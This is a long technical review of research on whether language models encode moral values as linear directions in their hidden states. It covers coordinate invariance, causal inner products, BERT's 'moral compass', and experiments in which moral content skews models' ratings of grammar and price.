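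A context at (1, 1) moves to (1, 0.5). Its log odds for "kind" over "cruel" remain 2 (1 + 1 before the move and 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 after it), and its log odds for "fair" over "unfair" remain 0.5 (1 − 0.5 before and 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 after). The same holds for every other context and word, so no conversation could distinguish the two models, even though their cosines support opposite conclusions about care and fairness.

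Some geometric facts survive such changes. Parallel differences remain parallel, and a flat boundary that separates two sets of texts remains flat. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) sort common measurements by the changes that leave them intact:

| Permitted changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear change, plus a shift | Number of dimensions that a set of directions spans; whether one subspace contains another |
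| Rotation, uniform scaling, shift | Cosines and angles between directions; leading principal components |
| Rotation and shift only | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering vector |

Measurements further down the table assume more about the coordinates. Probe accuracy assumes very little, at least when the probe has no penalty on large weights. A cosine between two value directions assumes a fixed definition of which directions are perpendicular.

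Comparing a probe's weights with a difference in means requires a further assumption. Under the change of coordinates A, a difference d between hidden states becomes Ad, but the probe's weights w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same output. Both are lists of 2,048 numbers, so it is easy to miss that they transform differently. The angles of 44 to 48 degrees that Reblitz-Richardson found between the two kinds of direction therefore depend on the coordinates as well as on the foundations.

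### The causal inner product

If training does not determine which directions are orthogonal, an added principle can. Park and colleagues proposed that causally separable concepts should be orthogonal. A causal inner product is any inner product that meets this condition.

To find such an inner product, they assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept gives no information about the value of a separable concept. For example, knowing that the word is French does not help to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They derive a family of inner products from this assumption and choose the simplest, uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this inner product divides each product of coordinates by the variance of that coordinate across the vocabulary, then adds the results.

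Suppose the word vectors in the example have a variance of 1 on the first coordinate and 0.5 on the second. The causal inner product of the care and fairness directions is then 1 × 1/1 + 1 × (−0.5)/0.5 = 0. Doubling the second coordinate quadruples its variance to 2, which gives 1 × 1/1 + 2 × (−1)/2 = 0, so the product is now the same in both equivalent models. The inverse covariance matrix also turns the reading direction into the writing direction, since λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

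Tests of the idea used the final layer of LLaMA-2 7B and 27 concepts, such as verb endings, sex, capitalization and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the difference between the two words in a pair aligned with the direction computed from the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but those for related concepts, such as different verb endings, were not. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction did not. Adding enough of the male-to-female direction to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

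This repair limits what geometry can reveal about values. A referee who favours his old club is loyal but unfair, and an official who reports her own brother is fair but disloyal. Loyalty and fairness can therefore vary independently, so the principle requires their directions to be orthogonal. A right angle between them would then confirm the choice of inner product but give little evidence of how the model relates the two values. The principle also doesn't determine a unique inner product. It leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for setting them.

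*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the reported orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. The criticism also covers *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), which extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". Random directions in a high-dimensional space are close to orthogonal anyway, and Lee and colleagues note that rescaling by the covariance can bring them even closer. The related concepts that were not orthogonal are therefore better evidence for the causal inner product than the many unrelated concepts that were orthogonal.

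### Where a transformer allows the change

The argument so far concerns the model's last step, but most value directions come from hidden states in earlier layers. Whether the same freedom exists there depends on the architecture.

Inside attention, cosines between keys can change without changing what the model computes. Each attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token it can attend to, and their inner products determine how much information flows between the tokens. As Yao and colleagues point out, any invertible change to the queries can be undone by a matching change to the keys. Many current models also rotate queries and keys according to the tokens' positions. This restricts the permitted changes to rotating and rescaling separate pairs of coordinates, which can still alter cosines. But these changes cancel within the head before it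 adds its output to the residual stream, so they don't affect angles between hidden states.

Stretching the residual stream itself would require applying A to everything the layers write to it and undoing A in everything they read from it. Normalization prevents this. In the usual design, each layer divides the hidden state by its overall size before reading it. If A doubles the second coordinate, it lengthens (1, 1) by a factor of 1.58 but leaves (1, 0) unchanged. The divisor would therefore change by a factor that depends on the text, and no fixed adjustment of the weights could compensate. Rotations are still possible because they preserve lengths, but they also preserve cosines.

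Part of this freedom returns after the last normalization. Models typically multiply each coordinate by a learned constant there and then compare the result with the output word vectors. Halving one constant and doubling the matching coordinate of every output word vector makes the change described in the example. If the model has separate vectors for input and output words, the changed model is still a working transformer and makes the same predictions.

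Cosines between hidden states in the residual stream are thus better defined than cosines between output word vectors, but they still describe only one set of weights. Yao and colleagues argue that a more general conclusion requires showing that the geometry is stable across training runs with different random starting points. An angle between care and authority in a single model might be an accident of its training. Even a well-defined angle may not be meaningful, because later layers may rely heavily on some coordinates and ignore others.

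### Why training may produce straight lines

The best defence of ordinary cosines is that training systematically favours some equivalent solutions over others. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) model text as the product of hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female", which together determine the next word. They give two reasons why such concepts should become directions.

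One reason concerns contexts that leave a concept open, such as "The ruler of the kingdom is a". Suppose the model has learned that the odds of female over male are the same whatever the other concepts are. Then λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) and λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man)) are equal in every such context, because both equal the log odds of female over male. The two differences can therefore disagree only along directions orthogonal to every such context vector, and they are parallel within the space that these vectors span. This argument uses only inner products between contexts and words, so it holds under every permitted change of coordinates. However, the assumption of constant odds is demanding. It holds when the concepts occur independently of one another, and loyalty and authority presumably do not.

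The other reason concerns contexts that determine the concept's value. If the text has made clear that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability near 0, so training keeps increasing λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). Many directions for the difference γ(queen) − γ(king) would achieve this, but gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, tends in such problems towards the one with the widest margin. The same contexts affect every male–female pair, so the differences all end up pointing in the same direction. Under further assumptions about the start of training, the context-side direction also aligns with it.

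If the context-side and word-side directions of each concept coincided, ordinary angles would have a meaning. Predictions fix the inner product between one concept's context-side direction and another's word-side direction, and this product is 0 for unrelated concepts. The word-side directions of unrelated concepts would therefore also have to be orthogonal in the ordinary sense.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found average cosines of at least 0.97 between the directions that should match. In LLaMA-2, the corresponding directions were visibly aligned, but much more weakly. The simulations also produced nearly orthogonal directions for statistically dependent concepts. A right angle between the directions for two values is therefore poor evidence that a model treats those values as independent, even if the theory is correct.

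The proofs cover only the final layer and a simplified version of training. Lee and colleagues note that experiments on sentiment, truthfulness and political perspective find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where no comparable theory exists. The theorems therefore don't prove that a model has a loyalty direction in layer 8.

Some evidence from inside the layers suggests that next-word prediction helps form these directions. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 lexical, grammatical and semantic concepts at 19 stages of training in two Pythia models. At each stage, they fitted probes and measured how sensitive the prediction error was to movement along the probes' directions, compared with the directions of probes fitted to random labels. For 11 of the concepts in the smaller model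 and 9 in the larger, this sensitivity first peaked before the probes' ability to decode the concept rose most steeply. For some concepts, including parts of speech, the sensitivity then fell while the probes could still decode the concept well. A direction that is easy to decode late in training may therefore matter less to the model's predictions than it did earlier.

### One direction in many contexts

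A loyalty direction found from stories about families is of little use for measuring loyalty in general if loyalty at work has a different direction. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure how similar a concept's directions are in two contexts by taking the cosine α between them. In their basic example, the concept is shape and the contexts are colours, so α compares the difference between red squares and red circles with the difference between blue squares and blue circles.

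They also derive how α affects a probe that is trained in one context and tested in another. The error rate is approximately Φ(−αd/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the distance between the two class averages in the new context, and σ is the spread of the texts along the probe's direction. Suppose d is four times σ for loyal and neutral stories about work. A probe trained on family stories would misclassify 2.3 percent of them if α were 1, 16 percent if it were 0.5, and 50 percent, the same as guessing, if it were 0. These figures assume a cut-off adjusted to suit the work stories, and the error rates could be higher without that adjustment.

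Earlier theories, including that of Jiang and colleagues, predict that α should approach 1. Yang and colleagues find that it often stops well short of 1, and in one image network it rose and then fell during training. In the simplest networks they solve exactly, α ends at 1 only if the concept makes the same difference in both contexts, either to the inputs or to the outputs the network has to produce. Loyalty plausibly has a low α, because standing by a friend and standing by a criminal gang call for different continuations in most stories.

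The nonlinear steps of a network also weaken the alignment. When Yang and colleagues removed nonlinearities from an image model, DINOv3, and a language model, Gemma 4, the directions agreed better across contexts and the probes transferred better in both models. Where researchers read the vectors can therefore affect how general a value direction appears.

### What makes a vector a representation

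Even if all these assumptions hold for loyalty, the vector might only correlate with it. *Representation in large language models* gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

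Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If half of the texts are loyal, the label has an uncertainty of 1 bit. A probe that is right 95% of the time, with errors equally common for loyal and non-loyal texts, reduces this to 0.29 bits, so the vectors carry at least 0.71 bits about the label. But they also carry information about other things. The paper's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets and not the ink because the traveller uses it only for information about the streets. Similarly, a vector that correlates with loyalty, formal language and family words represents whichever of these the rest of the network uses it for information about.

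A representation can guide behaviour that fails. A traveller who always holds a map upside down will get lost, but is still using a map. Likewise, a model could represent loyalty and use that representation to write convincing traitors.

Unlike Harding's criteria, the four conditions don't include error, which is hard to establish from correlations. Suppose the sentence about the man whose brother is the gang's hostage scores high on the loyalty direction. This could be a mistake about loyalty, or the direction could correctly represent staying with a group for any reason. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The model's further behaviour can help decide between the two readings. If steering along the direction makes the model predict that the man would stay even after the gang released his brother, the model is treating him as loyal, which is a reason to call the high score an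 error.

None of these criteria involves angles. An invertible change of coordinates can alter the angles between vectors, but it preserves all the information in them, and later steps can still use that information if they undo the change. A model could therefore meet all the criteria for representing both loyalty and fairness even if the cosine between their directions meant nothing.

The four conditions also apply only to representations that are meant to fit the world, as maps and beliefs are. Someone who holds a value instead tries to make the world fit the value. A vector could therefore meet all four conditions for representing loyalty even if the model does not itself value loyalty.

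## Is there a direction for right and wrong, and is it specifically moral?

Early researchers looked for a single moral direction, with things people should do at one end and things they shouldn't at the other, rather than dividing morality into loyalty, fairness and so on. They found directions that agree fairly well with human answers. But wrong acts also tend to be unpleasant, so a direction that ranks murder below kindness might reflect morality, emotional tone, or just good versus bad.

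### A moral direction in BERT

In 2019, Jentzsch and colleagues proposed a way to score the morality of actions with an embedding model. They embedded a question such as "Should I kill people?" along with the answers "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". The score was the question's cosine similarity to the "yes" answer minus its cosine similarity to the "no" answer, so a negative score marked the action as a "don't". They averaged the score over ten question templates, including "Is it okay to ...?" and "Is it polite to ...?", to reduce the influence of any one phrasing.

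Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, applied this score to Sentence-BERT, an embedding model made from the language model BERT. They then replaced the answers with a direction. To find it, they put a set of verbs into the question templates, averaged the embeddings of each verb's questions, and took the first principal component of these averages. The moral score of any new phrase was its projection onto this component.

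The idea of a moral direction came from Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender direction. Gender has natural pairs, such as "he" and "she", whose differences isolate it, but "steal" has no agreed opposite. Schramowski's team therefore used a mixed set of verbs and relied on the largest difference among them being between good and bad.

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) compares the direction with human judgment. The direction is the first component computed from 64 verbs, and it explained 25.64 percent of the variance. Two groups, 29 people in Darmstadt and 234 people recruited online from ten countries, answered yes or no to 117 questions. The direction's scores correlated at 0.78 with the first group's answers and 0.79 with the second group's. The second and third components had correlations close to 0.

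The score also depended on the context in which a verb appeared. "Killing people" had the lowest score, −1.0, but "killing time" scored 0.4. In another test, the team used 966 pairs of similar sentences, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable action, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. The direction identified the acceptable sentence in 84 percent of pairs.

Other scores are odd given how people judged the same actions. Helping old people scored only 0.1 and greeting guests scored 0.7, although nearly everyone in both groups approved of each. Eating meat scored −0.6, the same as stealing a friend's girlfriend, but the Darmstadt group was evenly divided about eating meat and about 90 percent of the online group approved of it.

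### What the verbs had in common

The choice of verbs may explain why greeting guests scored higher than helping old people. The positive verbs include "smile", "relax", "cuddle" and "enjoy", which are pleasant but not particularly moral, and the negative ones include "murder", "torture" and "traumatize". Someone looking for a direction for pleasantness could have chosen almost the same list. Greeting guests has more in common with smiling and hugging than helping old people does.

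General positivity also shaped the list itself. Jentzsch and colleagues collected their "dos" and "don'ts" by searching a set of word vectors for the verbs most strongly associated with general positive and negative words. In 2019, Schramowski and colleagues checked their question-and-answer scores against these same associations. The correlation was 0.88 for Sentence-BERT, up from 0.73 for an older embedding model. This shows that the scores track how positive a verb is, but not that they track morality in particular.

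The human answers don't isolate morality either. People can answer yes to "Should I ...?" because something is sensible, polite or enjoyable. Everyone in the Darmstadt group answered yes to having savings and to having fun, and neither is a moral duty.

To justify their selection of verbs, Schramowski and colleagues repeated the analysis with three random sets of common English verbs. The first component's correlation with the human answers was 0.64 and 0.60 for two of the sets, and −0.01 for the third. The selected verbs clearly did better, but the two high correlations are surprising because many of the random verbs, such as "fold" and "fry", have no obvious moral content. Being good or bad may simply be one of the main ways verbs differ, especially in questions that ask for approval.

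The team also used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text generator. At each step, the filter removed candidate words that would take the text's score below a threshold. For prompts that already leaned towards toxic language, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71 to 31 percent with a threshold of 0. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowered it only to 29 percent, but made the text more positive. GPT-2 then continued one prompt about "someone being an" with "angel in my life". A direction for pleasantness would presumably filter text in much the same way.

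### Pleasantness and fairness in newer embeddings

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (FAR AI, 2023) studied pleasantness directly, using pairs of situations that people had ranked by how pleasant they were. The first principal component of an OpenAI embedding model's vectors identified the more pleasant situation about 74 percent of the time, close to the accuracy of a BERT model trained for the task. The pairs come from a collection of ethics tests, which includes them because classical utilitarianism judges acts by the pleasure and pain they cause. But one situation can be more pleasant than another without anyone in it having acted better.

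The first principal component of the embeddings can predict pleasantness in one model and whether people think one should do something in another. These may not be the same component, since the models and texts differ. Neither result alone shows whether its component represents morality or pleasantness.

*Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (Fitz, 2023) looked at fairness instead. Fitz scored sentences on a measure built from factors that affect people's judgments of fairness, such as legitimacy, need and responsibility, and mapped the shape of the cloud formed by their GPT-3.5 embeddings. The cloud split into a fair and an unfair region, which Fitz interpreted as a moral dimension. However, unfair treatment is also bad for the person who suffers it, so sentences about good and bad luck might split in a similar way.

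### Osgood's three dimensions

Osgood's research on the semantic differential gives a reason to expect a general direction for good and bad. When people rate words on many scales, their ratings on different scales tend to be correlated. Words that they rate as kind, for example, they also tend to rate as pleasant and beautiful. Osgood and his colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many scales. They repeatedly found three:

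- Evaluation: good against bad, along with scales such as kind–cruel and pleasant–unpleasant.
- Potency: strong against weak.
- Activity: active against passive.

Evaluation usually explained the most variance. It does not distinguish moral badness from other kinds, so "murder" and "earthquake" can both be rated bad, strong and active even though only murder is morally wrong.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) found a similar structure in the stored token vectors of language models. It computed a direction for each of 28 scales from pairs of antonyms, then projected 301 words onto these directions. The projections correlated highly with human ratings and reduced largely to three dimensions that resembled those in the human data. Moving a word along one direction also changed its position on others in proportion to the cosine between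 the directions, so steering towards kindness could also make something seem more beautiful.

A direction can mostly measure general evaluation and still seem to measure morality. Suppose that one axis represents general evaluation, a second represents specifically moral content, and a supposed moral direction is (0.8, 0.6). A deadly earthquake at (−5, 0) then has a projection of −4, and a petty fraud at (−1, −3) has a projection of −2.6, so the direction ranks the earthquake as more immoral than the fraud. But if the test contains only human acts, and the worst acts are also the most unpleasant, the direction will agree well with people's moral ratings and the test won't reveal the problem.

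### Good deeds, good sentences and expensive watches

One way to test the rival explanation is to vary moral goodness independently of other kinds of goodness, as *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) did with grammar and price. The study started with 17 sentences: seven about moral acts, three about neutral ones and seven about immoral ones. The acts ranged from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd.

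For the grammar test, they wrote four versions of each sentence, ranging from no errors to four or more. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." For the price test, they added an irrelevant object at four price levels. In the kidney sentence, the narrator notices a watch on the nurse's wrist, which may be a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega. Each set contains 68 sentences.

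People readily distinguished morality from grammar. One group rated the sentences for morality and another for grammar, with about 41 ratings per sentence, and the correlation between the two groups' ratings was only 0.05. Morality and retail price also had a correlation of 0.05 in the second set, but this only confirms that the design was balanced. Nobody asked people to estimate the prices, and they might also give a watch a lower price if it appeared in a story about a crime. The comparison with human judgment is therefore much stronger for grammar than for price.

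The models rated the sentences on scales from −10 to 10. In Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, the moral ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the grammar ratings and 0.73 with the price ratings. For grammar, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water, although that sentence contained a small grammatical error as printed.

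The effect ran almost entirely in one direction. The moral ratings of Qwen2.5 7B had a correlation of 0.97 with human moral ratings and hardly changed with grammar or price. Grammar and price ratings were the ones that changed with morality, and to very different degrees in different models:

| Model | Grammar ratings: correlation with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: correlation with morality | Price ratings: correlation with actual price | Price ratings: correlation with morality |
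|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

"Morality" here means human moral ratings for the grammar test and the model's own moral ratings for the price test.

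Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show no sign of the effect. In Cho and colleagues' table, the grammar effect was strongest in GPT-3.5, a closed model, and almost absent in GPT-OSS 20B, an open one, although they describe it as found largely in open models and not in closed ones. Size doesn't explain the differences either, since the number of parameters had correlations of only 0.03 and −0.08 with the two effects. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which may reflect how their developers trained them.

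The table also suggests that morality affects a rating most when the model is bad at the task. Qwen3 14B rates grammar accurately, with almost no influence from morality, but it rates prices badly, with a large influence. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because morality and grammar are nearly uncorrelated in these sentences, and so the squares of a rating's correlations with the two cannot add up to much more than 1. If a rating's correlation with grammar is 0.96, its correlation with morality can be at most about 0.28.

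But a model might also rely on a story's tone when it can't estimate a watch's price. The price scale made the task harder because its only anchors were about $0 at −10 and over $1 million at 10, so a $25 watch and a $7,500 watch could both belong near the bottom.

### Could unusual sentences explain the effect?

Models might give immoral acts and bad grammar low ratings because both are rare in the training text, rather than because the models conflate moral and grammatical goodness. To test this, Cho and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a model predicts less well. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity correlated at −0.589 with grammar ratings but only −0.149 with moral ratings.

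We can estimate the correlation between moral and grammar ratings with perplexity held constant from these figures. If r is the original correlation, and r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of perplexity with the two ratings, this partial correlation is (r − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)). It is about 0.47, compared with an original r of 0.46, so perplexity explains essentially none of the correlation. The team also wrote more versions of the sentences and selected ones whose perplexity didn't differ between levels of grammar. For these, the correlation was still 0.40.

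This control is convincing for the one model it covers. A more general weakness is that the 68 sentences contain only 17 different acts. The analyses treat four versions of the same act as independent observations, so they probably overstate how certain it is that the results hold for other acts.

### The same confusion in hidden states

Cho and colleagues then looked for the effect inside the models. They computed a moral direction as the difference between the mean last-token hidden states of 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones. They computed the grammar direction in the same way from correct and incorrect sentences, and the price direction from expensive and cheap objects.

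The moral sentences are better chosen than a list of pleasant and unpleasant verbs, because they don't just contrast cheerful words with grim ones. The good acts include smuggling clean water into a war-torn city under threat of being shot and standing between a civilian and a gunman, and both descriptions contain frightening words. But readers are still likely to feel differently about a heroic rescue than about a mass killing.

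The direction passed two checks. Projections of 464 other moral scenarios onto it correlated significantly with human moral ratings. Projections of animals, US states and kinds of weather did not correlate significantly with ratings of the animals' size, the states' temperature or the weather's wetness. The second check shows that the direction doesn't track every rating scale. It can't show that the direction tracks morality rather than pleasantness, because none of these three scales is about good and bad.

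In Qwen2.5 7B, projections of the grammar sentences onto the moral and grammar directions correlated at 0.75 at layer 21. This was the highest correlation of any layer, so it overstates the typical value. At that layer, a sentence's position on the grammar direction depended more on how moral the act it described was than on how many errors it contained. Its position on the moral direction didn't depend significantly on the number of errors.

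The results for Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, are harder to interpret because one table in the paper shows that errors strongly affect the grammar projections at layer 20, while another shows almost no effect at that layer. If the second table is correct, the "grammar direction" didn't measure grammar in these sentences, and its correlation with the moral direction is little evidence of how the model relates the two concepts.

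A single all-purpose direction for good and bad could produce the observed asymmetry, even though the asymmetry seems to count against one. If such a direction were behind both measurements, errors should lower the moral projections too, but only slightly, because a wrong verb ending is a trivial fault compared with a mass attack. Suppose the acts range from −10 to 10 in general goodness and grammatical errors subtract at most 1. Errors would then barely affect the moral projections, while the large differences between acts would easily affect the grammar projections.

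Price is harder to explain with a shared component of general goodness. In early layers, the moral and price projections correlated positively in three models, at 0.25 to 0.37. In middle layers, the correlations were negative, reaching −0.80 at layer 17 of Qwen2.5 7B, although the same model's moral and price ratings correlated at +0.73. If both directions consisted mainly of general goodness, the projections should have correlated positively. However, the price direction came from bare object names, such as "Fabergé egg" and "plastic Easter egg", so it may not measure the same thing in whole sentences.

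### Embedding models and base models

Cho's team couldn't examine hidden states in closed models, so they used embedding models from OpenAI and Google instead. They computed directions from descriptive phrases, such as "grammatical" and "well written" minus "ungrammatical" and "poorly written". In OpenAI's model, the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.58, while a direction for physical movement had a correlation of only 0.04 with each.

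Projections onto the grammar direction correlated at 0.68 with human moral ratings but only 0.14 with human grammar ratings. Someone who used this direction to sort essays by grammar would largely be sorting them by how admirable their contents were. A direction's label and the phrases used to compute it can therefore be poor evidence of what it measures in new text. Price projections correlated with morality at 0.62 in Google's model but not in OpenAI's (−0.06).

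Instruction tuning doesn't seem necessary for the effect. Cho and colleagues found significant correlations between moral and other projections in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B. They suspect one cause is that the training text uses "good" for very different things.

However, they overstate the result when they describe the effect as equal in base and instruction-tuned models. The two versions of Qwen2.5 7B were statistically indistinguishable in the middle layers. But in Mistral-Small, the two versions' correlations differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price at the layers compared. Correlations can't exceed 1 in size, so in both cases one version's correlation must have been positive and the other's negative. Instruction tuning evidently changed the relation a great deal in that model.

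### Reversing the moral direction

To find out whether the moral direction affects the other ratings, Cho and colleagues altered it while the models were rating sentences. They replaced each token's hidden state h at a given layer with

h′ = h − α(h·u)u,

where u is the unit vector of the moral direction. With α = 1, this is ordinary directional ablation. It didn't have reliable effects in their preliminary tests, so they used α = 2, which they call double ablation. This reverses the moral component instead of removing it. With the honesty direction from the first example, (0.6, 0.8), double ablation moves the vector (4, 3) to (−1.76, −4.68), and its projection changes from 4.8 to −4.8.

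Intervening in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. It also brought the model's grammar ratings closer to human ratings and raised the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Results for Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B were consistent with these. The intervention had no consistent effect on ratings of size, temperature and wetness.

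Ignorance therefore doesn't fully explain the bad price ratings. Reversing a moral component can't teach a model what an Omega costs, so the model must already have had some of this information, and the moral content of the sentence interfered with the model's use of it. The result also shows that the direction affects the model's answers.

This result doesn't show how the model would rate prices with no moral information. Suppose a price rating is a × price + b × morality, where price and morality are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Its correlation with price is a/√(a² + b²). Changing b to −b leaves this the same, so completely reversing the moral influence wouldn't have improved the ratings. The improvement suggests that b moved closer to 0. Plenty of moral information evidently remained, since the moral ratings still correlated at 0.68 with human ones. The reversed component may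 have cancelled part of this information's influence on the price ratings.

The experiment also can't show whether the interfering content was moral. It seems to rule out that the direction represented only a general goodness that the model used to judge grammar, because reversing that should have made the grammar ratings worse. But if the direction represented how distressing the events were, reversing it would have produced the same improvement by stopping distress from affecting the grammar and price ratings.

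### Separating the moral from the pleasant

Better test sentences could distinguish these possibilities. The table below gives the projections expected if a direction represented only morality, only evaluation in general, or only emotional tone.

| Sentence | Morality | Evaluation | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hail destroyed the orchard. | Neutral | Low | Low |
| The knife was too blunt to cut bread. | Neutral | Low | Near neutral |
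| She sat with the dying stranger all night. | High | Mixed | Low |
| The thieves laughed and opened the champagne. | Low | Mixed | High |

Pairs of sentences with the same outcome but different moral responsibility would make a more precise test. For example, "He rolled the boulder onto the hikers' tent" and "The storm rolled the boulder onto the hikers' tent" differ only in their subject. A direction for emotional tone should give them fairly similar projections, while a moral direction should put the first far below the second. Malice is upsetting in itself, so the two don't match perfectly in tone, but researchers could ask people to rate how upsetting each sentence is and keep only the pairs with equal ratings.

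Such ratings would also help with existing data. Suppose people had rated the pleasantness of the actions in Schramowski and colleagues' study, and these ratings correlated at 0.8 with both the direction's scores and the yes-or-no answers. Controlling for pleasantness would then reduce the reported correlation of 0.78 to 0.39. If both correlations with pleasantness were 0.88, the result would be close to zero. These values are invented, but they show that even a correlation of 0.78 is compatible with a direction that contains no specifically moral information.

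A researcher could also compute a direction for pleasantness from sentences without moral content, such as ones about weather and food, and subtract it from the moral direction. If what remained still predicted moral ratings among equally pleasant sentences, the model's vectors would contain moral information beyond pleasantness. A failure would be harder to interpret, because when the two directions are close together, the subtraction leaves a short vector that can consist mostly of noise from the original estimates.

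Cho and colleagues controlled for grammar, price and several attributes unrelated to good and bad, and for perplexity in one model, but not for emotional tone. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral directions with directions for non-moral concepts, but didn't control for emotional tone either. The evidence therefore supports a direction along which good acts differ from bad ones, and in some models this direction affects judgments that should have nothing to do with morality. The evidence doesn't yet show that the direction would still separate right from wrong if the right act were painful and the wrong one pleasant.

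## Are different values arranged as psychological theories predict?

A model can have one direction that separates good acts from bad ones and still distinguish kinds of good and bad. Psychologists who distinguish several values also make claims about how they relate, which researchers can compare with the angles between value directions. Schwartz's circle implies an angle for every pair of values. Moral Foundations Theory only divides its foundations into individualizing and binding ones, which is one reason *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023) uses Schwartz's values instead.

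### Six foundations with something in common

Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per moral foundation on OLMo-2 1B and compared the directions of the probes' weights. The 15 pairs of foundations had an average cosine of 0.26 at layer 7. The average stayed between 0.23 and 0.27 in all the layers where resampling gave fairly stable directions, and every published cosine was positive. Cosines near 1 would have suggested that the model only detects moral content in general, and cosines near 0 that it represents the foundations as six unrelated concepts.

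One can picture each direction as a part that all six share plus a part of its own, which is at right angles to all the other parts. An average cosine of 0.26 means the shared part makes up 26 percent of each direction's squared length.

To find out whether this part is moral, Reblitz-Richardson compared the foundations with the six non-moral concepts, which had an average cosine of only 0.013 with one another with matched neutral sentences as the baseline. The moral average was higher by 0.22, with a 95 percent interval of 0.20 to 0.24 from resampling. When the non-moral concepts shared the same neutral sentences, their cosine was 0.53, so a poor choice of neutral text can create more similarity than the foundations have.

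The comparison with matched sentences uses a fair method, but the concepts it uses are too unlike each other. Tense and sentiment are unrelated, while care and loyalty are both kinds of moral concern. Directions for six sports or six illnesses would presumably share a component too. The result therefore shows that the foundations are more alike than unrelated concepts are, but not that they share something specifically moral. The shared component could also be emotional tone, which the study did not control for.

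The similarity comes from training. In the untrained model, the foundation directions had an average cosine of 0.06 and the probes did no better than chance. After 5,000 training steps, the average cosine was 0.34 and the probes were 97 percent accurate. By step 36,000, the cosine had fallen to 0.29, so the foundations may become slightly more distinct as training continues.

### Are the six directions really different?

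Random errors in two estimated directions are almost at right angles to each other, so they lower the cosine between the directions. If each estimate were 45 degrees from the true direction, which the resampling scores allow, the true average cosine would be 0.52, twice the observed 0.26. If all six foundations shared a single moral direction, the errors would have to be about 59 degrees to produce the observed cosine. For a difference in means, errors of that size would give a resampling score of about 0.76, but the scores at layer 7 were higher, at 0.81 to 0.84. The directions therefore probably differ, but less than the published cosines suggest.

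The finding that the six directions span five dimensions adds little. As noted earlier, five is the most that six centred directions can span, and random directions also span five. Six nearly identical directions would too if their small differences were random, because centring removes the average direction. The count therefore rules out six identical directions, but not a single moral direction with noise added.

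The probes' accuracy also doesn't show that the model distinguishes between the foundations. Each probe learned to separate sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences, not from sentences about other foundations. All six probes could therefore be accurate even if the model represented only whether a sentence was about morality.

Reblitz-Richardson grouped OLMo-2 7B's vectors for the moral sentences by similarity, without using labels, and the groups barely matched the foundations. The best layer scored 0.032 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The vectors hardly formed groups at all, so this is weak evidence against the foundations in particular, but it does show that the foundations aren't the main way these sentences differ.

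### Individualizing and binding foundations

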